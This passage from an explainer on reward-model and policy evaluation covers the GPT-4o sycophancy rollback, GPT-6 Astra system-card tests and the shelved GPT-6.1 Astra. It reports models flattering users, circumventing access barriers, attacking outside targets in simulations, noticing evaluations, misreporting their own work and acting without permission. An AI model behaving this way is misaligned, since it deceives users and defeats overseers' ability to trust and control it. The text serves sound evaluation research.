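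The Allen Institute for AI made most of its choices for *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) by measuring the final stage, policy quality. GPT-4o labelled the comparisons and the policy learned from them through DPO, so the main recipe had no separate reward model to test. The researchers chose between sets of preference data by training a policy on each and scoring it on development benchmarks, and they held other benchmarks back until the end. They compared AI annotators in the same way and found that labels from several strong models produced policies with nearly the same average score. A short DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes little enough compute to make this practical, but it would be much harder with a frontier model and a long reinforcement learning run.

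### GPT-4o in April 2025

Testing the finished policy doesn't always catch a bad one. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

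OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came about. The company usually tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones and evaluates the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an added reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

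An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a candid reply or a flattering one, and the candid reply earns 0.6 more reward. Three changes to training each reduce that lead by 0.25. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the exact solution to the penalised problem gives these results:

| Changes applied | Candid reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
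| None | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| Any one | 0.35 | 3% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 27% |
| All three | −0.15 | 82% |

A team that tested each change separately would never see more than 3% flattery. It would have to test the changes together and measure flattery specifically.

OpenAI tested the combination. Its offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

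The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back the update despite its favourable numbers. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

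The A/B test was not fully independent of the new reward, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The test also counted users' preferences between replies and their patterns of use. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a policy that learns to flatter them scores higher on both the reward and the test. Bai and colleagues ran a similar risk when they had crowd workers judge policies trained on those workers' own labels.

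OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update put too much weight on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy one flattering reply but be worse off after a month of them. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure.

Checking the reward earlier might have helped, but only against the right labels. A reward model trained on thumbs-up data could predict further thumbs-ups very accurately and still score flattering replies above candid ones. A more useful test would have careful annotators choose between candid and flattering replies, then compare how the combined reward ranked the same replies before and after the changes. This would take far less work than training another policy. Neither post-mortem mentions such a test or gives an accuracy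 figure for any of the reward signals. Even with full access to the training run, OpenAI said only, in an early assessment, that each change "may have played a part".

OpenAI responded by making hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers.

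It is less clear how far developers should trust such impressions. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, odd behaviour is common in new models, it can be very hard to work out what is wrong, and relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. The GPT-4o testers were right, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how many good updates the company would delay by acting on such doubts. A vague complaint may be most useful as a reason to build a specific test, which developers can then run on every later model.

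### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

By 2026, OpenAI was publishing a good deal about its tests of finished policies, but less about the rewards used to train them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, lists better grading during reinforcement learning among the reasons for the model's improved behaviour. Its sections on training and alignment give no accuracy figures for the graders and no explanation of how they are checked. An outside reader therefore can't tell whether more accurate grading produced the better policy.

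OpenAI built several of its final tests after training had finished, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't have practised on them. In one test, the model meets a barrier during office work, such as being refused access. GPT-6 Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and used an automated monitor to look for serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Another language model simulated the results of the tested model's actions, so OpenAI checked whether the simulation was realistic. A judge trying to tell each simulated record from the real one chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

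For health questions, OpenAI prefers HealthBench Professional to the original HealthBench because gains on the newer benchmark have predicted gains on other held-out tests much better. This is an argument from surrogate validity, but OpenAI's system card gives no figures to support it. OpenAI also corrects the scores for length, which can change the models' ranking. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 points before the correction and trailed it by 0.5 points after.

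Tests of a finished policy can disagree, so a developer who runs only one may miss a problem. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard security puzzles with a forbidden shortcut nearby, and the model never attacked the shortcut. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it hard security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

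GPT-6 Astra may also have noticed that it was being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, its written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. If a policy has learned to seek reward, as some of the o3 checkpoints in the study by Højmark and colleagues seemed to, its behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

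### A release stopped at the last stage

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model fell short on safety. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering these faults.

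In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress and seldom to block a release. In 2026, a poor result on deception helped stop the release of a model that was more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI based its release decisions in both years on tests of the finished policy, but in 2026 one of those tests measured the fault that mattered.

Stopping so late was expensive because OpenAI had already trained the model. Zeff reports that the company will now concentrate on making future models safer. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and at describing its own work honestly. These gains evidently didn't carry over automatically to the next model.

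OpenAI has been moving some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, places alignment testing when employees start using a model, before its public release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training alongside fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, in which testers deliberately look for failures. These methods can catch a fault sooner, but they all examine the policy, so they don't replace checking the labels or the reward.

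### What each measurement costs and reveals

| Measurement | Cost and delay | Telling candidates apart | Locating a fault | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator accuracy | An expert's time for each comparison checked | Good for annotators and their instructions | Finds wrong labels directly | Distant |
| Reward model accuracy | Little, once a labelled test exists | Good for rejecting weak models, poor among strong ones | Shows which kinds of prompt cause errors | Distant, and ignores the spread of scores |
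| Best-of-n | Many scores, but no training | Often good | Isolates the reward model, because the policy is fixed | Closer for selection than for training |
| Short training runs | One or more runs per candidate | Limited by differences between runs | Mixes the reward with the training settings | Close, but early leaders can fall behind |
| Tests of the finished policy | A full training run first | Good for common faults, expensive for rare ones | Poor | Closest, if the tests cover the right behaviour |

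Developers need more tasks to tell candidate models apart when the behaviour they are measuring is rare. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks and got 34 serious flags for one model and 73 for the other, a difference of nearly four standard errors if the flags were independent. With 1,000 tasks, it would have expected about one flag for each model, too few for a useful comparison. A reward model benchmark avoids this problem because every comparison gives a result, but it may include few examples of rare failures.

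A reward model with a higher average score can also be worse at the task a particular developer cares about. In the results from Malik and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads RewardBench 2 with an average of 84.1, against 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on maths, Gemini scores 89.8 and the Skywork model 77.6, so a developer building a maths tutor would have good reason to test Gemini as a judge.

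Tests at different stages are most useful when they can fail for different reasons. If a team trains on users' ratings and then runs an A/B test on users' ratings, both measurements can miss the same fault. The team might learn more from a few hundred comparisons labelled by experts than from a larger A/B test.

### Screening twelve reward models

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has twelve candidate reward models for a cooking assistant, all trained from its own policy, as Malik and colleagues advise. A short training run takes 300 GPU-hours and a full one takes 3,000. Two short runs for every candidate would take 7,200 GPU-hours, so the developer starts with tests that use less compute.

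The developer first measures accuracy on 1,000 comparisons between the starting policy's answers to the assistant's own prompts. It could work out harm-aware accuracy from the same policy with little extra effort. Three reward models score between 55% and 62%, and the other nine score between 70% and 77%. If two reward models typically disagree on 20% of the comparisons, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is about 1.4 points, so a lead of less than about three points could easily be chance. The developer drops the three weakest and keeps the other nine.

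If accuracy had no connection with policy quality among those nine, as seemed true of the strong reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, keeping only the top three would lose the best one two times out of three. Keeping more than three adds little work, because the next test also takes fairly little.

For that test, the starting policy writes 64 answers to each of 500 new prompts, and each reward model picks the answer it scores highest from the first four and from all 64. Judges who don't know the source compare each pick with a random answer from the starting policy. The developer wants a high win rate at 64 that is no lower than the win rate at four, because a drop is a sign of overoptimisation. Frick and colleagues' benchmark records both the highest score on such a curve and the score at its end for a similar reason. Five of the developer's nine reward models do poorly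 on the test, including A, the most accurate.

The remaining four each train two policies in short runs with different random seeds:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-4 wins | Best-of-64 wins | Wins after short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 60% | 51% | Not run |
| B | 76% | 59% | 68% | 54%, 50% |
| C | 74% | 58% | 66% | 65%, 62% |
| D | 73% | 57% | 63% | 57%, 60% |
| E | 71% | 58% | 65% | 64%, 66% |

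Reward model B was the best at selecting answers, but the policies trained with it are the worst. Both runs did badly, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The developer reads some of the policies' answers and finds long, irrelevant replies, such as a page on the history of the egg timer in response to a question about boiling an egg. The developer can now test whether B scores the same advice higher when it is padded. The short runs revealed the problem, but this test takes less compute and is better for confirming the cause.

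C and E are too close to separate. Their averages differ by 1.5 points, and with 500 judgements per run, the average of two runs has a standard error of about the same size. The developer gives both a full training run instead of choosing E immediately, because an early lead can fade, as it did in the Princeton group's experiments.

The screening takes about 2,500 GPU-hours, roughly a third of what two short runs for all twelve candidates would have taken. It doesn't save any judging, since the judges make 13,000 comparisons (9,000 for the best-of-n test and 4,000 for the short runs), compared with 12,000 if every candidate had gone straight to training. A program can do part of the judging if the developer can write enough prompts with checkable answers, such as safe cooking temperatures.

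Before release, the developer tests the winning policy on fresh prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If the four reward models in the short runs had been equally good, the highest average would have overstated its policy's true win rate by about 1.5 points. The developer also tests for faults that its rewards and earlier judges were not meant to detect, such as agreeing with a user who insists that pink chicken is safe to eat.
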